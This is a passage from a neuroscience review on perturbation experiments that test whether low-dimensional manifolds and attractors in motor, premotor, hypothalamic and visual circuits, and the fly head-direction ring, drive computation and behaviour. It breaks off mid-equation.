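If the dynamics on the manifold do the computing, pushing activity along the manifold should change both later activity, in the way those dynamics predict, and the movement. A push off the manifold should fade without changing the movement. Two other accounts of motor cortex fit the same recordings. The circuit might be able to produce activity in many dimensions but use only a few for a simple task, or input from elsewhere might steer the activity at every moment.

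| Account | Push on the manifold | Push off the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics on the manifold compute | Lasting, predictable effect | Fades |
| The circuit has dynamics in many dimensions | Lasting effect | Lasting effect |
| Outside input steers the activity | Fades | Fades |

An off-manifold push that fades is therefore weak evidence that the manifold computes, because outside steering would make it fade too. Pushes along the manifold are more informative, but they have to change the movement in the way predicted by dynamics that researchers estimated from undisturbed activity. A change in movement alone isn't enough, because in the example of the hundred neurons and the muscle, exciting neuron 1 moves the muscle whatever shape the activity has.

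### Unnatural activity

Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz argued in 2017 that a push may reveal little about normal function if it takes the population outside its natural range of activity. On the three-neuron ring, the state for a heading of 120° is (0.5, 2, 0.5). A laser that raised only neuron 2 to 6 would produce (0.5, 6, 0.5), which no heading produces. If the animal then turned the wrong way, the experiment would show how later areas respond to a state they never normally receive, but natural activity might still steer the animal correctly. If the animal turned the right way, the cause might be neuron 2 alone rather than the ring's overall state.

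They also object to calling recordings "correlational" and stimulation "causal". An experiment supports a causal claim about whatever the experimenter randomises. Randomising laser pulses therefore shows what the pulses do, but drawing conclusions about natural activity also requires assuming that the evoked activity resembles it in the respects that matter.

The argument is weaker against a test of confinement, which checks whether the circuit returns from a state it doesn't normally visit. Even in such a test, very large pushes can mislead, because neurons near their maximum firing rate respond differently, as the units of rank-one network A did.

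### Light pulses in monkey motor cortex

The most direct comparison of the three accounts is *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, a preprint that O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues posted in December 2022. It apparently has no peer-reviewed version. Two monkeys saw a target, waited for a cue, and reached in one of four directions. On some trials, a 200 ms laser pulse excited neurons at one of four sites in primary motor or dorsal premotor cortex. The researchers recorded between 205 and 246 neurons around each site.

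The light displaced the population's activity by more than the largest distance between any two states it visited on trials without stimulation. Yet the hand followed its usual path, and the displacement decayed rapidly once the laser turned off. Behaviour changed only when the pulse hit premotor cortex at the moment of the cue, which modestly delayed the start of the reach. The light also shifted the states for all four directions by the same amount, which preserved the differences between them.

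These results count against the account in which the dynamics are high-dimensional. When O'Shea and colleagues applied random perturbations to a network model of that kind, it produced long-lasting responses unlike any in the recordings.

However, the light did not push activity off the manifold, at least as PCA defines it. The displacement had a larger component along the main principal components of normal activity than a random push would have had. A linear model of the dynamics, fitted to trials without stimulation, predicted that this component would fade slowly, at the pace of the reach, but it faded much faster.

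### Why a push along a principal component can fade

Two neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose neuron E excites both itself and neuron I with a weight of 5, and neuron I inhibits both with the same weight. With rates measured from baseline,

τ dE/dt = −E + 5(E − I),
τ dI/dt = −I + 5(E − I).

Subtracting the equations gives τ d(E − I)/dt = −(E − I), so any difference between the neurons decays with time constant τ. Adding them gives τ d(E + I)/dt = −(E + I) + 10(E − I), so a difference drives up the sum while it lasts.

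A pulse that raises E by 1 starts both the difference and the sum of the two neurons' activity at 1. The sum climbs to about 4.1 after 0.9τ and then decays. If a pulse raises both neurons equally, excitation and inhibition cancel and the activity only decays. Many different inputs therefore end in a burst in which both neurons fire together. PCA would rank this shared direction first, although activity along it has no further effect on the circuit.

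O'Shea and colleagues built a version of this circuit with 1,500 to 2,500 units. They restricted its lasting dynamics to a randomly chosen subspace with one hundredth as many dimensions as units. A random push of length 1 has a component of about √(1/100), or 0.1, in such a subspace, so nearly all of it lies outside the subspace. They fitted the model only to trials without stimulation, then randomly pushed its excitatory units. The responses were large, overlapped with the main principal components, and faded quickly, as in the monkeys.

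They conclude that the space in which activity varies most differs from the space in which a push has lasting effects. Rank-one network B had the same property, since its connections read a direction that its activity did not follow. The prediction that on-manifold pushes matter therefore fails in this experiment if "the manifold" means the leading principal components. It may hold if the manifold consists of the directions that shape later activity. The second definition could become circular, because a researcher could exclude every direction in which a push had no lasting effect. To avoid this, the researcher has to estimate the directions from undisturbed activity and then test them with new pushes.

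### Electrical pulses and the path of the hand

The second half of the study came close to such a test. Over 21 sessions, O'Shea and colleagues delivered currents of 20 to 160 microamps in two other monkeys during the same task. In some sessions, mostly those with the electrode in primary motor cortex, the current visibly bent the hand's path.

The current shifted the whole population much as the light had, but in many sessions it also drew the states for different reaches closer together. O'Shea and colleagues measured this contraction by dividing the variance between states during stimulation by the variance without stimulation, so 1 means no contraction and 0 means that all the states have merged. The contraction outlasted the current by hundreds of milliseconds. If outside input had been steering the activity along a fixed path, the states should have returned to that path quickly once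 the current stopped.

The model also predicted much of the recovery. Given the state at the end of stimulation, it predicted how the part of the disturbance that differed between reaches would change over the next 200 ms. These predictions correlated strongly with the recordings in most data sets and were better than those of a version with scrambled dynamics. This is good evidence that rules estimated from normal reaches still apply when activity is far from its normal path.

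The link to behaviour is less secure. At sites in primary motor cortex, hand velocity changed more when activity contracted more (R² = 0.63, p = 0.002), but the length of the overall displacement did not predict the change. In premotor cortex the trend was not significant. O'Shea and colleagues infer that stimulation alters a reach only to the extent that it alters activity in the subspace with lasting dynamics. But they didn't set the amount of contraction, and sessions differed in current strength and electrode position. A current that recruits more axons might contract local activity and also affect the muscles by a separate route. Pushing activity by equal amounts in chosen directions would be a stronger test.

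The low dimensionality may also depend on the task. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) had monkeys track a changing force, a task with only one external degree of freedom. They report that activity in primary motor cortex moved among many dimensions and several distinct computations. O'Shea and colleagues allow for a similar possibility, since a large circuit has room for many small orthogonal subspaces, one for each task. A single reaching experiment would then reveal only the subspace used for reaching.

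### Recovery of a plan in mouse premotor cortex

Planning offers a cleaner test than reaching because the animal has to hold one choice in mind. In a common task, a mouse feels a pole with its whiskers, waits, and then licks left or right depending on where the pole was. During the wait, activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a premotor area, differs depending on whether the mouse will lick left or right. Researchers can find the direction in state space that best separates the two kinds of trial and track the plan by measuring activity along that direction.

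In 2016, Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda, Shaul Druckmann and colleagues silenced ALM in one hemisphere while mice were planning. When the silencing ended, activity returned to the course it would have taken, selectively in the dimensions that determine the coming movement. It did not recover after they silenced both hemispheres. Cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, showed that each side can maintain a plan alone. Janelia's *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016) quotes Svoboda as saying "This is how an engineer would build a mission-critical system", that is, with the same function in several modules that can correct one another.

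*Relating circuit dynamics to computation*, a later abstract on the same kind of data, uses the term "dimension-specific computation" for the idea that some directions matter more than others. This idea agrees with the monkey experiments, although researchers chose the useful direction in ALM for its relation to the animal's decision rather than its variance.

Recovery varied between animals. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres at once while silencing one. Across 79 sessions in 27 mice, the average difference in firing between left and right trials at the end of the 1.7-second delay was 2.24 spikes per second with silencing and 2.87 without. The mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials with silencing and 83.9% without.

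These averages combine mice with two kinds of circuit. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its plan while the other was silenced, and the plan then recovered on the silenced side. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also abolished the plan in the right, and neither side recovered. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice to use the whiskers on the opposite side of the face, the dominant hemisphere switched, so this organisation was not fixed from birth.

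In both kinds of mouse, the two hemispheres represented the same choice on nearly every undisturbed trial. The hemispheres were somewhat less correlated in the robust mice, which hinted at the difference, but only silencing showed which plans would survive. A low-dimensional description of the choice alone would have looked much the same for both circuits.

### Two resting points instead of a line

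A plan that returns after a disturbance suggests an attractor but doesn't show which kind. The rank-one network with an overlap of 2 has stable states at 1.915 and −1.915. If a push moves it from 1.915 to 0.3, it returns to 1.915, but if the push moves it to −0.3, it settles at −1.915. A network with a line attractor would stay at 0.3 or −0.3, because it can rest anywhere along the line.

Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues (2019) looked for this difference in ALM by recording from inside single neurons and from populations, and by briefly disturbing activity with optogenetics. During the delay, activity moved towards one of two end points, one for each lick direction. After most disturbances, it still reached the correct end point. Occasionally it switched to the other, and the mouse then licked to the wrong side.

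These errors are some of the best evidence that the position of neural activity on the manifold matters for behaviour. The effect of a disturbance depended on where the activity ended up, and the wrong end point led to the corresponding wrong action. The result also corrects the usual picture of the manifold, because the circuit doesn't hold its activity at points along the continuous line that PCA would draw between the two end points.

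Arseny Finkelstein and colleagues (2021) used the same idea to explain how mice ignore distractions. They trained mice to detect a pulse of optogenetic stimulation in somatosensory cortex and report it after a delay. Further pulses during the delay influenced the choice less the later they came, although the activity they evoked still spread through the cortex without weakening. The activity in motor cortex that encodes the choice had become harder to shift.

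Finkelstein and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the recordings and found that the two attractors moved apart during the delay. In the rank-one network, moving the attractors apart makes a choice harder to reverse. With an overlap of 1.2, the stable states lie at about ±0.79, so a push of −1 from the positive state crosses zero and reverses the choice. With an overlap of 2, the same push moves the state from 1.915 to 0.915, and it recovers. This explanation fits the behaviour well, but the evidence that the attractors separate comes from fitted networks, which can contain false attractors.

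### Dependence on outside input

None of these experiments shows that the cortex generates its patterns alone. Sauerbrei, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical pattern generation during dexterous movement is input-driven*, tested whether it does in mice that reached for food. They forced motor cortex into an abnormal state, which prevented the reach from starting. When they stopped, the cortex either produced the normal reaching pattern at once, without passing through its usual starting state, or failed to produce it. If the starting state alone determined the pattern, the cortex should have had to return to that state first.

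Sauerbrei and colleagues then silenced the thalamus, a deep structure that relays signals to the cortex. This disrupted both the cortical pattern and the limb's movement, regardless of the stage of the reach. Stimulating the endings of thalamic axons in the cortex also disrupted both, to a degree that depended on the stimulation frequency. In simultaneous recordings, thalamic activity and the current state of the cortex each helped predict how cortical activity would change next. They conclude that the pattern generator extends across several strongly interacting regions.

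Planning depends on other regions too. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, Chabrol, Blot and Mrsic-Flogel (2019) silenced the dentate nucleus, which carries output from the cerebellum towards the thalamus, in mice performing a virtual-reality task. Preparatory activity in ALM fell almost immediately. In the circuit model of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021), a loop through the thalamus corrects activity in the dimensions that will affect the movement and lets it fluctuate in the others. The selective recovery that looks like a property of the cortical manifold could therefore come from a controller partly outside the cortex.

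This evidence is consistent with a larger circuit, including the thalamus and in ALM the opposite hemisphere, restoring activity in a few important dimensions, but not with motor cortex confining activity to the manifold by itself. O'Shea and colleagues agree that the dynamics they measured probably reflect cortex and thalamus working together. Their results are still hard to explain if the cortex only follows a path imposed from outside, since its own state helped determine what happened for hundreds of milliseconds after the current stopped.

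The claim about position has better support, particularly in ALM, where switches to the other end point coincided with licks in the wrong direction. This claim doesn't require the cortex to be self-sufficient. The experiments barely test the claim about shape, because they treat the relevant activity as a flat subspace or as two points on a line.

Monkeys can also recover faster when a task keeps supplying new input. Zheng, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Continuous sensorimotor transformation enhances robustness of neural dynamics to perturbation in macaque motor cortex*, electrically stimulated motor cortex while monkeys prepared to reach for a target that was either still or moving in a circle. The stimulation delayed reaches to the still target but not to the moving one, and population activity recovered sooner when the target moved. In their network model, continuous feedback corrected the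 disturbance quickly. How quickly activity recovers therefore depends partly on the task, so a rate measured in one task may not apply to the same cortex in another.

### Choosing the push

Most of these experiments used whatever displacement the laser or electrode produced, but two recent simulations suggest ways to choose it. In *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold*, a program steered a simulated spiking network along its manifold by choosing which images to show it. The network had learned to classify handwritten digits, and the images came from a compressed description of such digits. A controller that predicted each image's effect several steps ahead followed the target paths more accurately than one that only reacted to errors.

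This partly answers Jazayeri and Afraz's objection, because the activity arises through the network's ordinary sensory pathway. But in an animal, an image would also affect many other brain areas, so a change in behaviour might not come from the population the experimenter was steering.

The other proposal is to select neurons by their predicted effect on movement. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) uses network models that can predict the results of silencing whole areas. Researchers can use such a model to compute how much a small change in each neuron's activity would alter the movement. In a simulated mouse, they used these values to choose a few dozen neurons, then changed the movement by stimulating those neurons briefly.

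## Stimulating chosen neurons to test attractors

An electrode or an ordinary laser beam excites whichever neurons are near it, so the experimenter has little control over the direction in which activity moves through state space. Holographic optogenetics allows much finer control. Besides the light-sensitive protein used in ordinary optogenetics, researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active. One laser images the population, while a computer-controlled hologram splits a second laser into separate spots that excite chosen cells. The light acts strongly only where the beam is focused, so most cells above and below a target are unaffected.

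*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* compares holographic stimulation with older methods. Electrodes often excite axons that are only passing through the area, and ordinary optogenetics can target a type of cell but not, for instance, all the neurons that prefer the same stimulus. Holographic stimulation can target such a group, and can drive different neurons at different rates.

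To choose which neurons to stimulate, researchers record the population, fit a manifold, and find how much each neuron contributes to each coordinate. Exciting the neurons with large weights on one coordinate moves activity along it, but only approximately. Suppose a line has equal weights on 20 neurons and the light excites five of them equally. A change in activity of length 1 then has a component of √(5/20), or 0.5, along the line and about 0.87 perpendicular to it. Light also spills onto neighbouring cells. *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* describes a way to reduce this by measuring how each neuron responds to light aimed near it, then adjusting where the light is aimed.

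### Eight neurons in premotor cortex

Kayvon Daie, Karel Svoboda and Shaul Druckmann (2021) used holography to stimulate groups of eight neurons, in a circuit of about 100,000, in the premotor cortex of mice that had to remember which response to make. Daie explains in Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists identify brain circuit motifs that support short-term memory* (2021) that a single neuron retains its input for only about 10 milliseconds, so a memory that lasts seconds may depend on neurons that keep exciting one another.

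The light also changed activity in a sparse set of other neurons, preferentially ones that favoured the same response as the stimulated cells. Activity in both groups stayed altered for seconds, far longer than the light was on. The stimulation also biased the mouse's choice, although the mouse responded seconds later.

Exciting neurons associated with one response sometimes biased the mouse toward the other. Daie told Medical Xpress that the researchers could predict when this might happen from how the whole network changed. This partly supports the position claim, because the collective change predicted the choice better than the eight cells' preferences did. But the eight cells could have affected the choice through a few particular partner neurons.

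Stimulating different groups of cells affected different sets of partners, so the researchers concluded that the circuit contains many modules, each able to hold a memory independently. A single choice coordinate may therefore not fully describe the circuit. Suppose three modules can each rest at 1 for "right" or −1 for "left", and a researcher plots only their average. Starting from (−1, −1, −1), switching either the first or the second module raises the average to −1/3, but the two resulting states differ and both persist. A later area that added up the modules would treat the two states alike, so the average could be the right variable for explaining the choice and still leave out part of what the circuit stores.

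Inagaki and colleagues found two end points in the same kind of task, which is compatible with modules. Three such modules have eight stable states, but if a cue normally sets all three together, only (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) appear on undisturbed trials.

### A line attractor in the hypothalamus

The closest test so far of pushing neural activity along and across a fitted attractor comes from the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that helps control aggression, mating and other basic behaviours. Its circuits may work differently from those in motor or visual cortex.

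Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023, *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*) fitted a dynamical model to the activity of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus and found an approximate line attractor. Activity along the line correlated with the intensity of the mouse's aggressive behaviour. But a fitted model can show a line attractor that the circuit doesn't have, as with the feedforward chain that Qian and colleagues simulated. Even a real attractor could lie in another area that drives these neurons.

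In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested a line attractor by stimulating chosen neurons with light. The microscope requires the mouse's head to be fixed, which prevents it from fighting, so they had male mice watch other males fight instead. In freely moving animals, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor during fighting also did so during watching.

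Their model has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Within each of several regimes, the coordinates follow a linear rule,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + b + noise,
yₜ = Cxₜ + d + noise,

where y is the activity of the recorded neurons and C contains each neuron's weight on the two coordinates. An eigenvalue λ of A gives the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one time step, which corresponds to a time constant of |1/log|λ|| steps. With ten steps per second, an eigenvalue of 0.999 means a time constant of about 100 seconds, and one of 0.9 means about one second. In the fitted models, x₁ changed slowly, as position along a line attractor should, while x₂ changed much faster.

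Vinograd and colleagues then removed the other mice and stimulated five neurons at a time, in the dark, with two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. They chose neurons that responded to the light and had the largest weights on one coordinate.

When they stimulated x₁ neurons, each pulse moved activity up the line. Activity then fell part of the way back but stayed above its starting point, so the effects of successive pulses added up. The gains levelled off after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has an end. When they stimulated x₂ neurons, activity left the line and then returned close to where it had been. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither coordinate did not move activity along either one.

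In the most informative experiment, x₁ stimulation first moved activity to a new place on the line. x₂ stimulation then pushed activity off the line, and it returned to that new place instead of the baseline. A circuit with a single resting point would not do this unless it returned to rest very slowly. The light also activated the x₁ neurons about as strongly as a fight does, which partly answers the worry about unnatural states.

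This is good evidence for confinement, because the mouse was not watching a fight that could have supplied a slowly rising signal. The slow slide back means the line is only approximately an attractor. Neither kind of stimulation visibly changed the mouse's behaviour, perhaps because its head was fixed and it had no opponent. The claim that position on this line affects aggression therefore still rests on correlations.

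### Coupled cells and slow synapses

Individual x₁ neurons might sustain their own activity for a long time without the network. If so, exciting five of them would still appear to move the population along the line, because x₁ is a weighted sum that includes those five cells. To check this, Vinograd and colleagues excluded the stimulated neurons and all others within 50 micrometres of them from the analysis. Activity still accumulated in the remaining x₁ neurons.

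They also stimulated 25 x₁ neurons one at a time. Other x₁ neurons became more active and stayed so for some time, while x₂ neurons barely responded. About 36% of the effects of one x₁ neuron on another were larger than the largest effect of any x₁ neuron on an x₂ neuron. These measurements show that the cells influence one another, but not whether they do so through direct synapses or through other neurons.

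Across eight mice, the coupling between x₁ neurons correlated strongly with the line attractor's time constant, which the researchers had estimated earlier while the mice watched fights (R² = 0.87). This is weaker evidence for stronger connections than it appears, because they measured coupling as the total extra activity in x₁ neurons after the third pulse. That total would be larger in any network where activity decays slowly, even if the connections were no stronger. The correlation was weaker after the first pulse (R² = 0.59), when less activity had accumulated.

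Their network model suggests that the persistence also depends on slow chemistry. In a purely excitatory network, the time constant of the whole network is

τₙ = τₛ / |1 − λ|,

where τₛ is the time constant of a synapse and λ is now the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix. A network of fast synapses, with τₛ = 0.1 seconds, needs λ = 0.999 to reach a time constant of 100 seconds, and if λ falls to 0.998 the time constant halves. With slow synapses of 20 seconds, λ = 0.8 is enough, and a fall of 0.001 shortens the time constant by only half a second. Vinograd and colleagues found that slow synapses combined with inhibitory feedback best matched both the measured coupling and the persistence. The slow synapses could rely on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that act for longer than ordinary transmitters.

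If the model is right, someone who knew only that the circuit has a line attractor would not know which drugs could disrupt it. The line attractor is still a useful description of what the circuit retains, and it correctly predicted which perturbations would have lasting effects.

### Recalling a pattern in visual cortex

Exciting just two neurons in visual cortex can make a mouse respond. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained mice to lick when they saw moving stripes in one orientation and to hold still when the stripes were at right angles to that. The "lick" stimulus reliably activated an ensemble, a group of about 14 neurons that fired together. The researchers used a statistical model of which neurons predicted the others' activity to find cells that might activate the whole ensemble.

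Exciting two of these cells recalled the ensemble and improved performance when the stripes were faint. With no stripes on the screen, the same kind of stimulation could make the mouse lick, provided it recalled the ensemble. Exciting unselective neurons while clear stripes were on the screen disrupted the ensemble and worsened performance.

The condition about recall matters because it partly separates the effect of the stimulated cells from that of the collective pattern. If exciting the two cells leads to licking only when the other neurons also become active, the two cells alone do not account for the response. But the researchers did not control which trials produced recall, and greater alertness in the mouse might make both recall and licking more likely.

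An ensemble is also a weaker structure than a continuous manifold. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues define it as a cluster of similar population states, so their experiment did not test whether activity can remain stable at many points along a line or ring. The search for specially effective cells also fits the view that particular neurons and connections carry out the computation. But such cells may not be essential. According to *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, other groups have chosen 10 to 30 neurons by their average activity during the task, and stimulating them also recruited other neurons.

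Stimulated neurons in visual cortex don't usually recruit others. In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, exciting a small group of neurons suppressed the others on average, often for some time after the light came on. A brief activation of related neurons preceded the suppression only when the stimulated neurons encoded an illusory contour, an edge that people see although it isn't in the image. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* also reports mainly suppression, and in *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* the effect on similarly tuned neurons depended on how many cells the researchers excited. Visual cortex therefore doesn't complete every pattern that an experimenter starts.

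### Particular cells or a shared position

These experiments stimulate particular neurons, so when exciting five x₁ neurons has a lasting effect, the cause could be the new position on the line or some special property of those five cells and their connections. As in the interventionist test, experimenters can distinguish these explanations by exciting different cells to reach the same position.

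In a hypothetical group of six neighboring neurons, neurons 1 to 4 contribute equally to a line attractor, and neurons 5 and 6 do not contribute. Position on the line is half the sum of the first four neurons' firing rates, so moving 1 unit along it raises each of those rates by 0.5. Each push in the table raises two neurons' rates by 1.

| Neurons excited | Change in position | Remaining change, off the line |
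|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) |

If the circuit preserves position while other changes in activity fade, exciting neurons 1 and 2 should soon lead to the same state as exciting neurons 3 and 4, with all four rates up by 0.5. Exciting neurons 5 and 6 should cause no lasting change. If the effects depend on which cells are excited, exciting the first pair could have quite different results from exciting the second, even though both produce the same displacement.

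The match has to be in the coordinate that the circuit's connections read. That coordinate may differ in direction from the line that PCA finds, as it does in rank-one network B.

Vinograd and colleagues met half of this standard. They excited equal numbers of x₁, x₂ and unrelated neurons and found that the effect depended on the direction in which stimulation moved population activity. They did not compare separate groups of x₁ neurons that produced the same displacement. Their single-cell experiments come closer to this comparison, since many different x₁ neurons activated other x₁ neurons, but those results are averages and do not show that any two neurons moved the population to the same state.

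Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann excited different groups of neurons in one circuit, but they did not match how far each group displaced the circuit's activity, and the groups affected different partner neurons. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, mice learned to report the stimulation of 100 to 200 neurons in the part of cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, even though the researchers did not try to stimulate the same cells each day. This shows that a behaviour need not depend on one fixed set of neurons. But the mice might have detected any sufficiently large burst of extra activity, and the experiment did not test a position on a manifold.

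A failure of the matched test would be harder to interpret than a success. In the circuit with three modules, two pushes can change the average equally and still leave different states, because the average is too coarse a description. A researcher could then add a coordinate for each module and try again. If many more coordinates were needed, the description would approach a list of individual neurons, leaving little reason to call the manifold the cause.

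### Steering activity with a model

Matching displacements is difficult in practice because the same light can have different effects at different moments. The predictive controller from *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold*, which steered a simulated network with images, could help. It starts with a model of how the manifold coordinates z respond to an input u. At each step it does the following:

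1. It estimates the current z from the recorded neurons.
2. It uses the model to find the sequence of inputs that would keep z closest to a target path over the next several steps, within set limits on the input.
3. It applies only the first input in that sequence, measures z again, and repeats the calculation.

Measuring again after every input lets the controller correct for noise and for errors in the model.

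In principle, the inputs could be the amount of light on each chosen neuron instead of images. Suppose position decays by 10% per step and light on one group of cells raises it by half the light's strength:

zₜ₊₁ = 0.9zₜ + 0.5uₜ.

To hold z at 1, the controller has to replace the 0.1 lost at each step, so it applies light of strength 0.2. A second group of cells with half as much influence on z would need light of strength 0.4. The experimenter could therefore hold the population at the same position with either group and compare what the other neurons and the animal do.

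Nobody appears to have done this in an animal, though some of the necessary methods exist. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* notes that researchers have used a related control method with optogenetic stimulation in living neurons, but not to control position on a manifold. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* describes a proof of principle in which the population's current trajectory guided stimulation while mice judged textures by touch. Speed is one obstacle, because the controller has to finish its calculation before the activity changes.

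Accurate control would not confirm the controller's model of the circuit. In the simulation, a linear model fitted to a subset of the neurons could steer a strongly nonlinear spiking network because feedback corrected the model's errors. A controller could also hold activity at a chosen position in a circuit that does not use that position, so the experimenter would still have to check that holding different groups of cells at the same position leads to the same behaviour.

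## Wiring diagrams as a test of manifold models

Researchers had no wiring diagram for the circuits in the stimulation experiments, so they couldn't check which connections made the activity persist. In a few brains, they can now check this with a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. To make one, they image tissue layer by layer with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one layer to the next. The strongest test so far comes from the fruit fly's sense of direction, because theorists had described the necessary connections about 20 years before anyone could see them.

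### What ring models predicted

An animal in the dark can keep track of its heading for a while by adding up its turns. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that it does this with a ring attractor, a network with a ring of stable states, one for each heading. Only the cells that prefer headings near the current one are active, and researchers call this patch of activity the bump. As Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, most models assumed three sets of connections:

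- Heading cells with similar preferences excite one another, which sustains the bump, and those with different preferences inhibit one another, which prevents a second bump.
- Two groups of rotation cells receive both the heading and a signal of turning speed. One group projects back to heading cells slightly clockwise of its inputs and the other to cells slightly anticlockwise, so a turn moves the bump.
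- Visual cells contact the heading cells, so that landmarks can correct the errors that build up in the dark.

These assumptions were hard to check in mammals, whose heading cells are scattered across many brain regions. The fly is easier to study. Its heading cells, the E-PG neurons, have branches in a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body, where each neuron occupies one wedge of about 22.5°. As the fly turns, the bump physically moves around the doughnut. Langdon and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't require this layout, because the connections can form a ring even if the cells are scattered.

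### A second bump

A moving bump could be a copy of a signal from elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by creating an artificial bump. They held flying flies in place in front of a screen, let a natural bump form, and turned off the screen. The bump persisted in the dark. They then used a laser to excite E-PG neurons in a different part of the ring.

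As the new bump grew, the old one shrank and disappeared. When the laser stopped, the new bump settled at a natural height and stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the E-PG neurons only mirrored another circuit, the original bump should have returned.

The old bump might have disappeared because the new one blocked sensory input to the other E-PG neurons. To check, Kim and colleagues excited two places at once, one with constant laser power and the other with increasing power. Once the increasing power passed some threshold, the second bump always suppressed the first, which suggests that E-PG neurons inhibit one another, at least indirectly. A simple winner-take-all circuit would also allow only one bump, but its bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. The artificial bumps instead drifted to nearby positions, as they would in a ring attractor.

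Kim and colleagues also tried to infer the shape of the connections. In one model, the interaction between two neurons varied as the cosine of the angle between them, and in another, excitation reached only near neighbours. The cosine model predicted that a bump would need more laser power to jump 180° than 90°. They found no significant difference (p = 0.102), and the required power also matched the local-excitation model. Vivek Jayaraman, the senior researcher, told the Simons Foundation that the circuit was "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" (*In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, 2017).

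This is strong evidence for confinement. It doesn't show that the bump's position affects behaviour, because the artificial bump barely changed how the flies flew. In 2019, however, Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues rotated the bump in flies that were walking on a steady course. The flies turned in the direction that would return the bump to its original position, so its position on the ring does affect steering.

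### The wiring under the microscope

Turner-Evans and colleagues traced neurons of each relevant type in an electron microscope data set of a whole fly brain. A synapse's appearance doesn't reveal whether it excites or inhibits, so they also measured which genes each type expresses to identify its likely transmitter. They then blocked the output of some types in live flies and observed the effect on the bump.

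| Role in the models | Cells in the fly | Wiring | Effect of silencing the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustain the bump | E-PG | Excite one another within a wedge | The bump dissolves |
| Suppress other headings | Δ7 | Receive input from many E-PGs and inhibit those with distant headings | One bump of normal width remains but moves erratically |
| Move the bump | P-EN1 | Receive input from E-PGs and excite E-PGs in neighbouring wedges | Not tested |
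| Correct it with landmarks | Visual ring neurons | Inhibit E-PGs | Without their visual input, tracking is as poor as in darkness |

The measured connections also resembled those in an earlier model of the circuit, which researchers had tuned to reproduce the bump's movements without knowing the real synapses. The resemblance appeared once Turner-Evans and colleagues extended the measured connections around the whole ring, assuming that the untraced wedges are wired like the traced ones. The agreement was encouraging but incomplete, because they had identified partners for only about 60% of the inputs to the traced cells and 40% of the outputs in the two main structures.

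Some of the wiring was unexpected. Since a single bump survives the loss of Δ7 output, other cells must also supply inhibition. Excitation is also spread over several cell types. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, which modeled the circuit before its synapses were known, suggested that cells called P-EGs excite the E-PGs directly. In the real circuit, the P-EGs excite P-EN2 cells, which then excite the E-PGs. Silencing the P-EN2 cells almost abolished the bump in the dark but left it intact when the fly could see a stripe.

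Models of visual correction also predicted that each landmark cell would inhibit the E-PGs least at the heading it signals. But Turner-Evans and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of synapses all the way round the part they traced. The predicted pattern may be in the strength of the synapses rather than their number, and indirect evidence from activity supports this. Someone relying on synapse counts alone would have wrongly concluded that the inhibition is about equal at every heading.

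In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) mapped the wider region, which contains about 3,000 neurons. Its wiring suggests that the Δ7 cells shape the bump into a cosine wave before passing it on. Cosine waves are useful because adding them is the same as adding vectors. For example, 3 cos θ + 4 cos(θ − 90°) equals 5 cos(θ − 53°), just as walking three steps north and four east leaves a person five steps from the start, 53° east of north.

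*Mapping the fly's 'brain in the brain'*, a commentary on the connectome, cautions that recordings still have to confirm many of the proposed functions. Recordings have already confirmed vector addition. Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon reported in 2022 that flies add such waves to compute their direction of travel, which differs from their heading when they walk sideways. This is some of the best evidence for the claim about shape, because the calculation needs both coordinates of the angle.

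### A continuous ring from a handful of cells

Theorists had assumed that a smooth ring of stable states requires a very large number of neurons. With few neurons, the bump should settle at a few preferred headings and ignore slow turns. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, looked for these faults in flies walking on a ball in the dark. The bump was usually in the same position when a fly set off again as when it had stopped, and it showed no sign of gathering at particular headings. In several flies it also followed slow turns accurately.

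They then showed mathematically how a small network can do this. In their model, the input h to neuron j obeys

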